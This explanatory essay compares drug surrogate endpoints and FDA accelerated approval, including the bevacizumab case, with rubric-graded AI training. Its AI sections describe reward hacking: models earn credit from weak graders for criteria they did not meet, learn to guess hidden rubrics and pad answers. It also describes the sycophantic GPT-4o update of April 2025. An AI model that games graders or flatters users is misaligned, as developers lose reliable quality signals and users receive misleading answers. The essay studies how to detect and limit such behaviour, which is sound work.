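Factors other than selection could also explain the larger effects in surrogate trials. A good surrogate often changes more than the outcome does, as LDL does with statins. The surrogate trials were also about half the size of the others, and small published trials tend to report large effects. A cleaner test would compare the same drug on both kinds of endpoint, but *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* had only three later trials with patient-relevant outcomes to compare. Those three showed smaller effects than the trials used for approval.

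So drug developers also optimize for their surrogates, though far less often than AI developers do in a training run. Patients are protected because the company then stops changing the drug, and a trial measures the outcome in new patients. AI developers can also freeze a model and test it, but many report the grade they trained on, or a very similar one, as the result.

### Picking the best-graded answer

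Selection alone does less damage than people often assume. Suppose a developer generates several answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest grade. Suppose also that grade and quality are jointly normal across the model's answers, with a correlation of 0.6. An answer graded $z$ standard deviations above average then has an expected quality $0.6z$ standard deviations above average. The table applies this to the answer the developer keeps.

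| Answers to choose from | Winner's expected grade | Winner's expected quality | Chance that the winner is worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | about 11% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | about 1% |

Quality rises by only 60% as much as the grade, and further gains take many more answers: going from 16 to 1,000 adds just 0.88 standard deviations of quality. But under these assumptions, a developer who picks the highest-graded answer from a larger set always gets a better answer on average.

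*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this shrinkage regressional Goodhart and points out that no imperfect measure can avoid it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A collapse requires a change in the relationship between the measure and the goal. The relationship may differ at extreme values, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone may also raise the measure directly without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters test scores. A model does much the same when it learns to add a phrase that the grader wrongly accepts.

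With a small change to the example, choosing from more answers can give a worse result. Suppose quality rises with the grade as before until the grade is 2 standard deviations above average, then falls by one standard deviation for each further standard deviation of grade. The highest-graded of 16 answers is still 0.87 standard deviations better than average, but the highest-graded of 1,000 is no better than an answer chosen at random. A developer would have little chance of noticing this in advance, because only about 2% of ordinary answers have grades that high. Across a sample of ordinary answers, the correlation between grade and quality would be 0.57 instead of 0.60.

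### How far training can safely go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) traced this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before rubric rewards were common. Human judgments cost too much to collect throughout training, so they let a large reward model play the part of the true standard. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For picking the best of $n$ answers and for reinforcement learning, respectively, they fitted

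$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$R$ is the gain on the true standard. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how useful the imitation is at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. Under best-of-$n$ selection, $R$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a better imitation allows more optimisation before $R$ starts to fall.

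Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) approached the question from the other side in *Correlated Proxies*. They asked how much improvement a developer can count on, given only the correlation $r$ between grade and quality among the starting model's answers. If $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_q$ are the gains in grade and quality, in standard deviations, then

$$\Delta_q \geq \frac{\Delta_g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

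The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is another measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one, and it grows quickly when the new model often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. Its square root is the most that the grade could have risen through the part unrelated to quality, so any rise beyond that must come from a real improvement in quality.

The guarantee doesn't assume normality or any other shape for the relationship, so it covers the example that reversed. But it soon stops guaranteeing improvement as selection gets stronger. For the best of $n$ answers, $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula guarantees some improvement only up to the best of 7. For the best of 16, it rules out only a fall in quality of more than 0.65 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 16 is at least 0.66 standard deviations better than average.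 A developer also needs to know the correlation with true quality, which is harder than applying the formula.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising a model for its chi-squared distance from its starting point, instead of the usual KL distance. Either penalty protects quality by limiting what the model can learn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that raising the KL penalty stopped a medical model from getting worse on physicians' criteria, but only when the model had almost stopped changing.

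### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rising grade reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training. The panel used the same rubrics, so any gap between the training grader's grades and the panel's had to come from the graders.

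Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training grader had changed from unmet to met since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel members judged unmet. They also evaluated the two medical runs separately on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
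| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | 83% medicine, 76% science | 92% in both |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
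| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, roughly two-thirds of the points the model was newly earning were for things it hadn't done. Models with two and four times as many parameters did no better. For them, that share started near 39% and also rose by about 25 percentage points.

Part of that climb may come from small variations in the grader's verdicts from one answer to the next, which produce some new credits between any two checks even if the model hasn't improved. Once real progress slows, these make up a larger share of new credits, and the rejected share rises without the grader getting any worse. This could explain most of the steady 15–21% under the strong grader. But it can't explain the whole pattern under the weak grader, where the training grade kept climbing long after the panel's grade had levelled off.

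The HealthBench decline was modest. Mahmoud and colleagues put it at 25% of the earlier gain, though their published scores give about 19%, and the final model still scored well above the untrained one. By this measure, training against the weak grader produced no net improvement in the second half of the run, but most of the gain from the first half remained.

Worse, an ordinary accuracy check would have revealed little of this. On answers written by older GPT-4 models, GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, matched medical experts with a macro-F1 of 0.763, compared with 0.802 for the strong grader and 0.797 to 0.809 for the panel members. A developer might reasonably have accepted a four-point difference to save money. But during training, the weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one.

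The graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of 53,447 cases, a criterion required two things and the grader accepted one. In others, the grader gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or for an answer that was merely on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model instead said that guidelines differ between regions, and the grader marked the criterion as met.

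To test how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the passages that earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, they gave credit 93% and 95% of the time, respectively. So the required content made some difference, but most of the credit didn't depend on it. This conclusion assumes that GPT-5.5 found and removed everything relevant, which is hard to do.

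A developer who can't afford a panel may be able to monitor training without one. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model the rubric along with the question and had it write ten answers. They then calculated how much less likely the same model was to write those answers when it saw only the question. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write, unprompted, what it would write with the rubric in view. It tracked the panel's grade closely in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking at about the same time as the panel's grade stopped improving, a problem that the training grade did not reveal.

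In the same measurements, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when shown the rubric. After training on the weak grader's verdicts, it never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The untrained model could already do much of what the criteria required, so a good part of the training must have taught it to guess what an unseen rubric would contain.

### A correct grader and an incomplete rubric

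Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether a strong grader is enough. They had the three panel models compare answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong grader and from the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel picked the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel picked the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show why.

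| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness, with about 90% of their weight given to content an answer should include and less than 9% to penalties for errors or unwanted material. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but can't list every way it might mislead. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria that rewarded content, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of those that guarded against errors. Its score for safety disclaimers rose fastest, from 26% of the available credit to 60%. The answers also contained more false statements, mainly because they contained more statements overall.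 The proportion of statements that were false was almost unrelated to how many of the content criteria an answer met.

But the comparison without a rubric put long answers at a disadvantage, because the panel was instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and mark down answers that list many items but get several wrong. On HealthBench's questions, whose physician-written rubrics put more weight on avoiding errors, the trained model lost by much less. The panel preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the questions where it had a preference, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

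A better grader still helped. Training with the weak grader lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong one.

### Grouping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the damage to adding up the verdicts on separate criteria to get a grade, which lets a model miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with easy extras. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

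| How the training reward combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When given only the message "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shorter answers didn't fix the problem, but changing the weighted sum fixed part of it.

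ProRubric, the method the paper proposes, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer satisfies everything in it:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight, ignoring minus signs. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as one saying that the group scores zero if the answer delays urgent care.

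Grouping would separate the two sodium bicarbonate answers that tied at 0.41, but a single debatable choice about where a criterion belongs can reverse their ranking. One grouping puts the recommended dose, the reason for caution and the overcorrection penalty together, worth 10 points, and the four calculation criteria together, worth 13. Answer B, the safer one, satisfies only the first group and scores 10/23, or 0.43. Answer A satisfies neither and scores 0. However, one of the calculation criteria requires the steps to 780 mEq and then the reduced dose, so it could just as well go in the dose group. If it does, Answer B fails that group and scores 0, while Answer A satisfies the other and scores 0.43. In ProRubric, a language model sorts the criteria into groups.

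The researchers also found a way to detect bad incentives before training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase produced. With ProRubric, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points, and adding a needless high-risk test lowered it by 5.8. Any developer with a rubric and a grader could run this check in a day or so.

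Grouping is only a partial remedy. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, leaving the model well below where it started. A single overall rating of the whole list, the variant that also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, did equally well without any sorting. A model trained without a reward, to imitate example answers from the same dataset, did better than both. Its appropriateness reached 66.3, above that of the untrained model, although it lost nearly 6 points on a medical exam.

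### Dropping criteria and stopping early

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still calculated the reward as a sum over criteria but made the rubric less predictable. At each training step, they removed a random share of each question's criteria before calculating the reward. They used the same reduced list for all 16 answers to a question so that the answers were compared fairly. A stock phrase that satisfies one generic criterion therefore earns credit only some of the time.

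GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Without dropout, the score Claude gave on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. In science, the score Claude gave fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

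Dropping about half the criteria reduced the decline. Between steps 400 and 600, Claude's average score in medicine was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it, and in science it was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it. When 60% of the criteria were dropped, the benefit disappeared, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers produced worse results than leaving the rubric unchanged.

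Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in several criteria, which makes randomly removing criteria less effective. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together.

The peaks with and without dropout were nearly the same in medicine (31.5% and 31.2%) and close in science (69.8% and 67.5%). A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have ended up with a better model than one who used dropout and trained to step 600. Dropout is mainly useful to developers who can't run a stronger grader every 20 steps, because those who can will know when to stop, at least as far as that grader is right.

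### Better rubrics

Rubrics can also fail because they don't distinguish good answers from excellent ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters in training. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal trained model multiplies the probability of an answer with grade $r$ by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If grades are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest grades makes up 63% of what the trained model writes, and the lowest tenth less than 0.01%. What the model learns therefore depends mostly on how accurately the rubric grades the top answers, and mistakes among poor answers hardly matter because the model stops giving them.

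They therefore had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers from stronger models, identify what made one better, and add that to the rubric. A model trained on health questions started getting worse after about 60 steps with the original rubrics, and after about 160 with rubrics refined on four pairs of varied, excellent answers. In the main evaluation, the refined rubrics raised the model's win rate against a strong competitor from 21.7% to 34.4%.

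The refined rubrics were still poor at choosing between two strong answers, the task that matters most according to the theory. They agreed with the reference preference on 47.9% of such pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as wrong. The decline still occurred with the refined rubrics, but later.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws in a rubric before training begins. One language model tries to write a bad answer that earns full marks, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places France in Asia. Another model then repairs the rubric, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. Grading with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass, and training with them produced the best model in 13 of 15 comparisons. This resembles looking for a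 drug's side effects before the trial and has the same limit, because the search finds only faults that the model writing the bad answers and the model checking them can recognise.

Fan and Yoon revise the rubric during training, and give credit for a criterion only if the grader also finds the required content and support for it in the answer. Revising the rubric addresses loopholes that appear only once a model starts to exploit them. It also changes the surrogate, so early and late grades are not comparable unless someone regrades both sets of answers with the same rubric.

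### Models as the standard of truth

In all these experiments, the main evidence that quality rose or fell comes from another language model.

| Experiment | Grader used in training | Stand-in for real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using physicians' criteria |
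| *Rubric Dropout* | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| *MetaRubric* | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

These stand-ins are also surrogates. They are better than the training grader in one important respect, because the model had no chance to learn their particular weaknesses. But they may share some weaknesses with the training grader. *Chasing the Tail* used models from a single family to write the rubrics, grade the training answers and judge the results, so learning to satisfy a bias common to that family would look like progress.

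Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias would raise or lower all of a judge's scores equally, so it couldn't make them fall while the training grade rises. That is correct, but they acknowledge that a judge's errors might change as the model changes. Training makes answers longer and more uniform, and graders' errors often depend on features like these, which is why the calibration checks in the previous section exist.

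In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two capable judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, chose without a rubric between the untrained model's answers and those of the model trained on the weighted sum. Their choices differed widely.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
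| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The judges agree that training helped on writing, so optimising a rubric isn't always harmful. On science, one judge found almost nothing but improvement and the other almost nothing but decline, so a researcher who used only one could have confidently published either conclusion, depending on which judge they chose.

Tests with known answers avoid the problem, and they show less harm. Training on the weighted sum lowered the small model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 62.6%, while ProRubric left it at 65.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, the weighted sum raised the score from 41.1% to 44.7%. The loss on MedQA is much smaller than the 28-point loss in appropriateness, probably because training harmed the model's writing more than its knowledge. The judge may also have exaggerated the harm. Physicians could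 help settle this by comparing a few hundred pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

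## Confirming the outcome after release and withdrawing what fails

Patients who could have been helped may die while waiting for proof that a surrogate predicts benefit. US drug law therefore lets a company sell its drug before that proof exists if it agrees to measure the outcome afterwards. An AI developer who releases a model because its grade went up takes a similar risk, but usually has no duty to measure the outcome.

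### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, at the height of the HIV epidemic, for drugs whose surrogate is only reasonably likely to predict benefit. If the required confirmatory trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company never completes it, the FDA can withdraw its approval of the drug for that disease.

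The company that sells the drug also runs the trial that could end its sales. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Confirming Hope* points out that manufacturers may have little incentive to show that a surrogate fails to predict the outcome. Recruiting patients is also harder once a drug is on sale, because they can get it without joining a trial that might assign them to the older treatment.

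Cancer drugs move from accelerated to regular approval sooner when the confirmatory trial starts early. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer indications that the FDA had converted to regular approval. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA granted accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that the trial be under way before approval or start within a set time. The same law requires companies to report on the trial's progress every six months and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

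### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, slows tumours by blocking the growth of their blood vessels. In February 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval to treat metastatic HER2-negative breast cancer in women who had not yet had chemotherapy for it. The evidence was a single trial, E2100, in which adding bevacizumab to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel lengthened median progression-free survival by 5.5 months but did not significantly lengthen overall survival.

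*Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes the doubts at the time. The FDA's advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval. Everyone in E2100 knew who was getting the drug, which could have influenced judgments about whether a tumour had grown. A blinded review of the scans found the same benefit, but 34% of the patients had been lost to follow-up. An earlier trial in previously treated women had found no effect on progression or survival.

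The FDA approved the drug anyway because the effect looked so large, but it required the manufacturer, Genentech, to submit results from two trials already under way, AVADO and RIBBON-1. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means the event happened at a lower rate with bevacizumab than with chemotherapy alone. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Trial and chemotherapy | Patients enrolled | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio, death |
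|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 722 | 5.5 months | 0.48 | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 736 | 0.9 months | 0.62 | 1.00 (0.76–1.32) |
| RIBBON-1, taxane or anthracycline | 622 | 1.2 months | 0.64 | 1.11 (0.86–1.43) |
| RIBBON-1, capecitabine | 615 | 2.9 months | 0.69 | 0.88 (0.69–1.13) |

The surrogate improved in every comparison, though by much less than in E2100, and no comparison showed a significant improvement in survival. The contrast with E2100 looks starker in the medians than in the hazard ratios, since a hazard ratio of 0.62 is still a sizeable delay in progression. The trials also couldn't rule out a modest gain in survival.

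Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, recommended withdrawal in December 2010. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) suggests that the E2100 result was partly luck. The investigators stopped the trial after 65% of the planned events, and an early estimate is more variable than a final one. Some defenders of the drug argued that it worked especially well with paclitaxel, but Pazdur saw no evidence for this. A later trial of the same combination, MERiDiAN, supports his view. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* reports that median progression-free survival in that trial was 11.0 months with bevacizumab and 8.8 months without it. This 2.2-month gap was smaller than the one in E2100, mainly because the women on paclitaxel alone did much better.

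The drug's harms were clearer than its benefits. Across the three first-line trials, 37% of women on bevacizumab had a severe, life-threatening or fatal adverse event, compared with 23% on chemotherapy alone. Pazdur attributed the deaths of about 1% of patients to the drug, although Vitry and colleagues report that the overall rate of treatment-related deaths was 1.8% in both groups. Genentech had no good evidence that women felt better on the drug, and the trials were poorly designed to find any, since most women had few symptoms when they enrolled and nobody recorded the symptoms of progression.

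The condition Genentech failed to meet did not require longer overall survival. According to Pazdur's memo, the FDA would have accepted a gain in progression-free survival similar to the one in E2100. The confirmatory trials could therefore have succeeded on the same surrogate they were supposed to confirm.

The advisers saw the new results in July 2010 and voted 12 to 1 to remove the indication. Genentech asked for a hearing, which took place in June 2011, and the FDA withdrew the indication that November. The withdrawal came three years and nine months after approval, although both confirmatory trials had been running from the start, and the procedure after the vote took 16 of those months.

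About 17,000 women with advanced breast cancer were taking bevacizumab when the FDA announced its plan. Most of the roughly 450 public submissions asked the agency to keep the indication, and some patients called themselves "super-responders". Pazdur replied that the women were also having chemotherapy, so nobody could tell from an individual case which treatment had helped. A member of one survivors' group reminded the hearing of women who had suffered severe bleeding and were not there to testify. The same difficulty in judging from individual cases arose in CAST, where the patients who responded well to the heart drugs would have done well anyway.

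Bevacizumab stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, said it would keep paying. But the published trial results had already led many doctors to stop before the FDA used its legal power. In 122 US cancer practices, use for breast cancer fell by 37% between May and November 2010, and by 63% just before the formal withdrawal.

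### How often the benefit was confirmed

Tibau and colleagues counted every accelerated approval for a cancer drug from 1992 to 2022, which came to 166 indications.

| Status in August 2024 | Indications | Median time since accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 (61%) | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 30 (18%) | 3.8 years |
| Still awaiting a decision | 34 (20%) | |

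The medians are too favourable because they leave out the 34 cases with no decision, some of which will be the slowest. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* looked at indications that the FDA had approved based on trials without a control group. Of 67 still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed the deadline for their trials. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn another 23, which had been available for an average of five years, and in one case for ten.

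Conversion to regular approval does not always mean that a drug has been shown to help patients live longer or feel better. Of the 102 converted indications, 34 had shown longer survival. Only 35 of the confirmatory trials had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) summarised a study by Liu and colleagues that followed 46 indications, approved between 2013 and 2017, for more than five years. The FDA had converted 63% of them, but only 43% had demonstrated a clinical benefit, so at least nine were converted without one.

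Some drugs may lengthen life even if no trial shows it, because patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which narrows the difference in survival. This is a fair defence of some drugs, but it doesn't explain why so few trials reported on quality of life.

Drugs that lengthened survival took a median of 2.2 years to convert, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Tibau and colleagues conclude that doctors and patients should treat a long delay as a warning. The gap is partly statistical, because a large benefit can be detected sooner and in fewer patients, but the advice is sound either way. A developer waiting for evidence that a grade predicts outcomes should probably become less confident in the grade as the wait goes on.

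### What patients gained from earlier access

The record looks better when compared with making everyone wait. Accelerated approval has brought drugs to patients about three years sooner, and some were very good. Imatinib, for example, transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates what older Americans gained from early access. From 2012 to 2020, about 179,000 people on Medicare received cancer drugs that had accelerated approval but were still awaiting a final decision.

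- About 45% took a drug for an indication in which it lengthened survival.
- About 17% took one for an indication that was later withdrawn.
- Together they gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, at an additional cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion.

That averages about five months per patient, but three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, provided 68% of the life years. The cost of each additional year of life ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma indications to $4.5 million for breast cancer indications.

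These figures come from a model built on trial results and insurance claims. When a prescription could have been for several indications, the researchers assigned it to one that lengthened survival, which makes the programme look somewhat better. Even so, the study is useful because it shows how judging surrogates only by their failures can mislead. A programme in which most approvals don't extend life can still save many years of life if a few approvals extend it substantially.

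Early approval also means smaller trials. The trials behind the 102 converted indications had a median of 143 patients, and more than two-thirds had no control group. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, argues that cheaper and faster trials lead companies to develop more drugs. It cites a 2015 estimate that each year cut from the time to market raises research investment by 7% to 23%. For some treatments there may be no realistic alternative. *From Survival to Significance*, the Duke Clinical Research Institute's report on a meeting of trial experts, notes that a trial of a preventive drug could need decades of follow-up.

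The case for releasing an AI model early is similar. If a new version gives better medical answers, every month of testing leaves users with worse ones. But patients who receive accelerated approval drugs have a serious disease and often few other options, which justifies accepting more uncertainty. Someone using a chatbot can usually keep using the previous version, which may be nearly as good.

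### Why a broken grade can go unnoticed

Accelerated approval requires a confirmatory trial for every indication. The shipping rule in Schultzberg's support-agent example has no such requirement, and a team that follows it runs A/B tests only on changes whose grades moved too little for the team to decide from the grade alone. The team measured the outcome of every change it considered before adopting the rule, but now has no outcome data for the changes it releases on the grade alone.

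If large gains in the grade stop helping customers, the A/B tests may not show it, because they cover only changes with smaller gains. Schultzberg proves that data from the tested range alone are consistent with any share of the released changes failing to help, from none to all. The team is assuming that the old relationship continues into a range it no longer tests.

Reward hacking would plausibly break the relationship in that range, because a model that has learned to exploit the grader can earn unusually large gains. Schultzberg simulates this with a relationship that reverses after a gain of 2 points in the true grade. Customers benefit as before up to that point, but each further point lowers the expected rate of resolved problems. A gain of 4 points now raises the rate by only 0.06 points, instead of about 0.46. Gains above about 4.8 points do harm on average.

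In the simulation, the team considered 150 changes in each period and released about 19 of them on the grade alone. Before the break, about 6% of these releases failed to help customers. Afterwards 31% failed, although the rule was supposed to keep the figure below 10%. The team was still running A/B tests on most of the other changes, but a monitor on those tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations.

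Schultzberg's remedy is to still test a random share of the changes that the rule would release, in what he calls audit experiments. The choice has to be random because changes picked for looking suspicious or being easy to test might not resemble the rest. If the old relationship holds, these changes should raise resolution by 0.38 points on average.

With audits of 40% of releases, the monitor detected the break in 96% of simulations, typically after 3.5 periods. The next table shows how many releases failed to help customers after the break.

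| What the team did | Releases that failed to help, per simulation |
|---|---|
| No audits | 59 |
| Used audit results to update the shipping rule | 31 |
| Used audit results to decide when to stop releasing on the grade alone | 23 |

Updating the rule worked less well because the new relationship rises and then falls, and the rule can only fit a straight line. After the break, no rule that releases changes based on the grade alone could have brought the failure rate below 21%, so the team had to go back to testing everything.

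In this example, audits add only about 8 A/B tests per period to the 120 or so that the team already runs. They also needn't delay a release, because most users can have the new version while a small random group stays on the old one.

The method is slow, however, for companies that make few changes. At this rate, 3.5 periods amount to about 27 audited changes. A company that makes hundreds of prompt edits a year could reach that number in months, but one that releases four new models a year would need almost seven years, even if it audited all of them.

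### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An audit's usefulness depends on the outcome it measures. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it very sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 28 April, three days after finishing the release, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

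According to OpenAI's account the following month, the update's scores on stored test questions looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the scores and A/B tests, and later called that the wrong decision.

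The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User approval therefore served as a surrogate twice, first helping to train the model and then helping to justify its release. A thumbs up doesn't show whether a user liked an answer because it solved their problem or because it praised them.

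The A/B tests were probably randomised correctly, and users probably did prefer the new version in the short run. The mistake was to treat that preference as the benefit. A well-run cancer trial can similarly measure tumour response correctly and fail to detect that patients aren't living longer. Auditing more releases wouldn't have helped if the audits, like the tests, had measured approval.

OpenAI found out quickly because users posted examples within days, and anyone reading them could recognise the flattery. An update that made the model slightly worse at spotting a dangerous headache would have produced no such examples, since each user would have seen one plausible answer. The rollback is evidence that OpenAI could correct a fault its users had noticed. Nobody published a measurement of how the April update affected people's decisions or health, so the rollback isn't evidence that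 OpenAI could detect a fault users couldn't see.

### Time, cost and authority

| | Cancer drug with accelerated approval | Change to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the outcome | Typically three to four years until a final decision | Days for a support ticket, years for many health outcomes |
| Cost of randomising | High, because hospitals must recruit and treat each patient | Low, because software can assign users |
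| Reversal | 16 months after the advisers' second vote on bevacizumab | About a day for GPT-4o |
| Who must run the trial | The manufacturer | Usually nobody |
| Who can compel withdrawal | The FDA | Rarely anyone, if the only fault is that users don't benefit |

AI developers have a large advantage in the second and third rows. Assigning users at random costs almost nothing, although finding out what happened to them can still be expensive. A developer can quickly go back to the old version of a model if it has kept that version and runs the model on its own computers. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), other people will have copies that it can't recall. Restoring the old version also doesn't undo what people have already done on the new one's advice.

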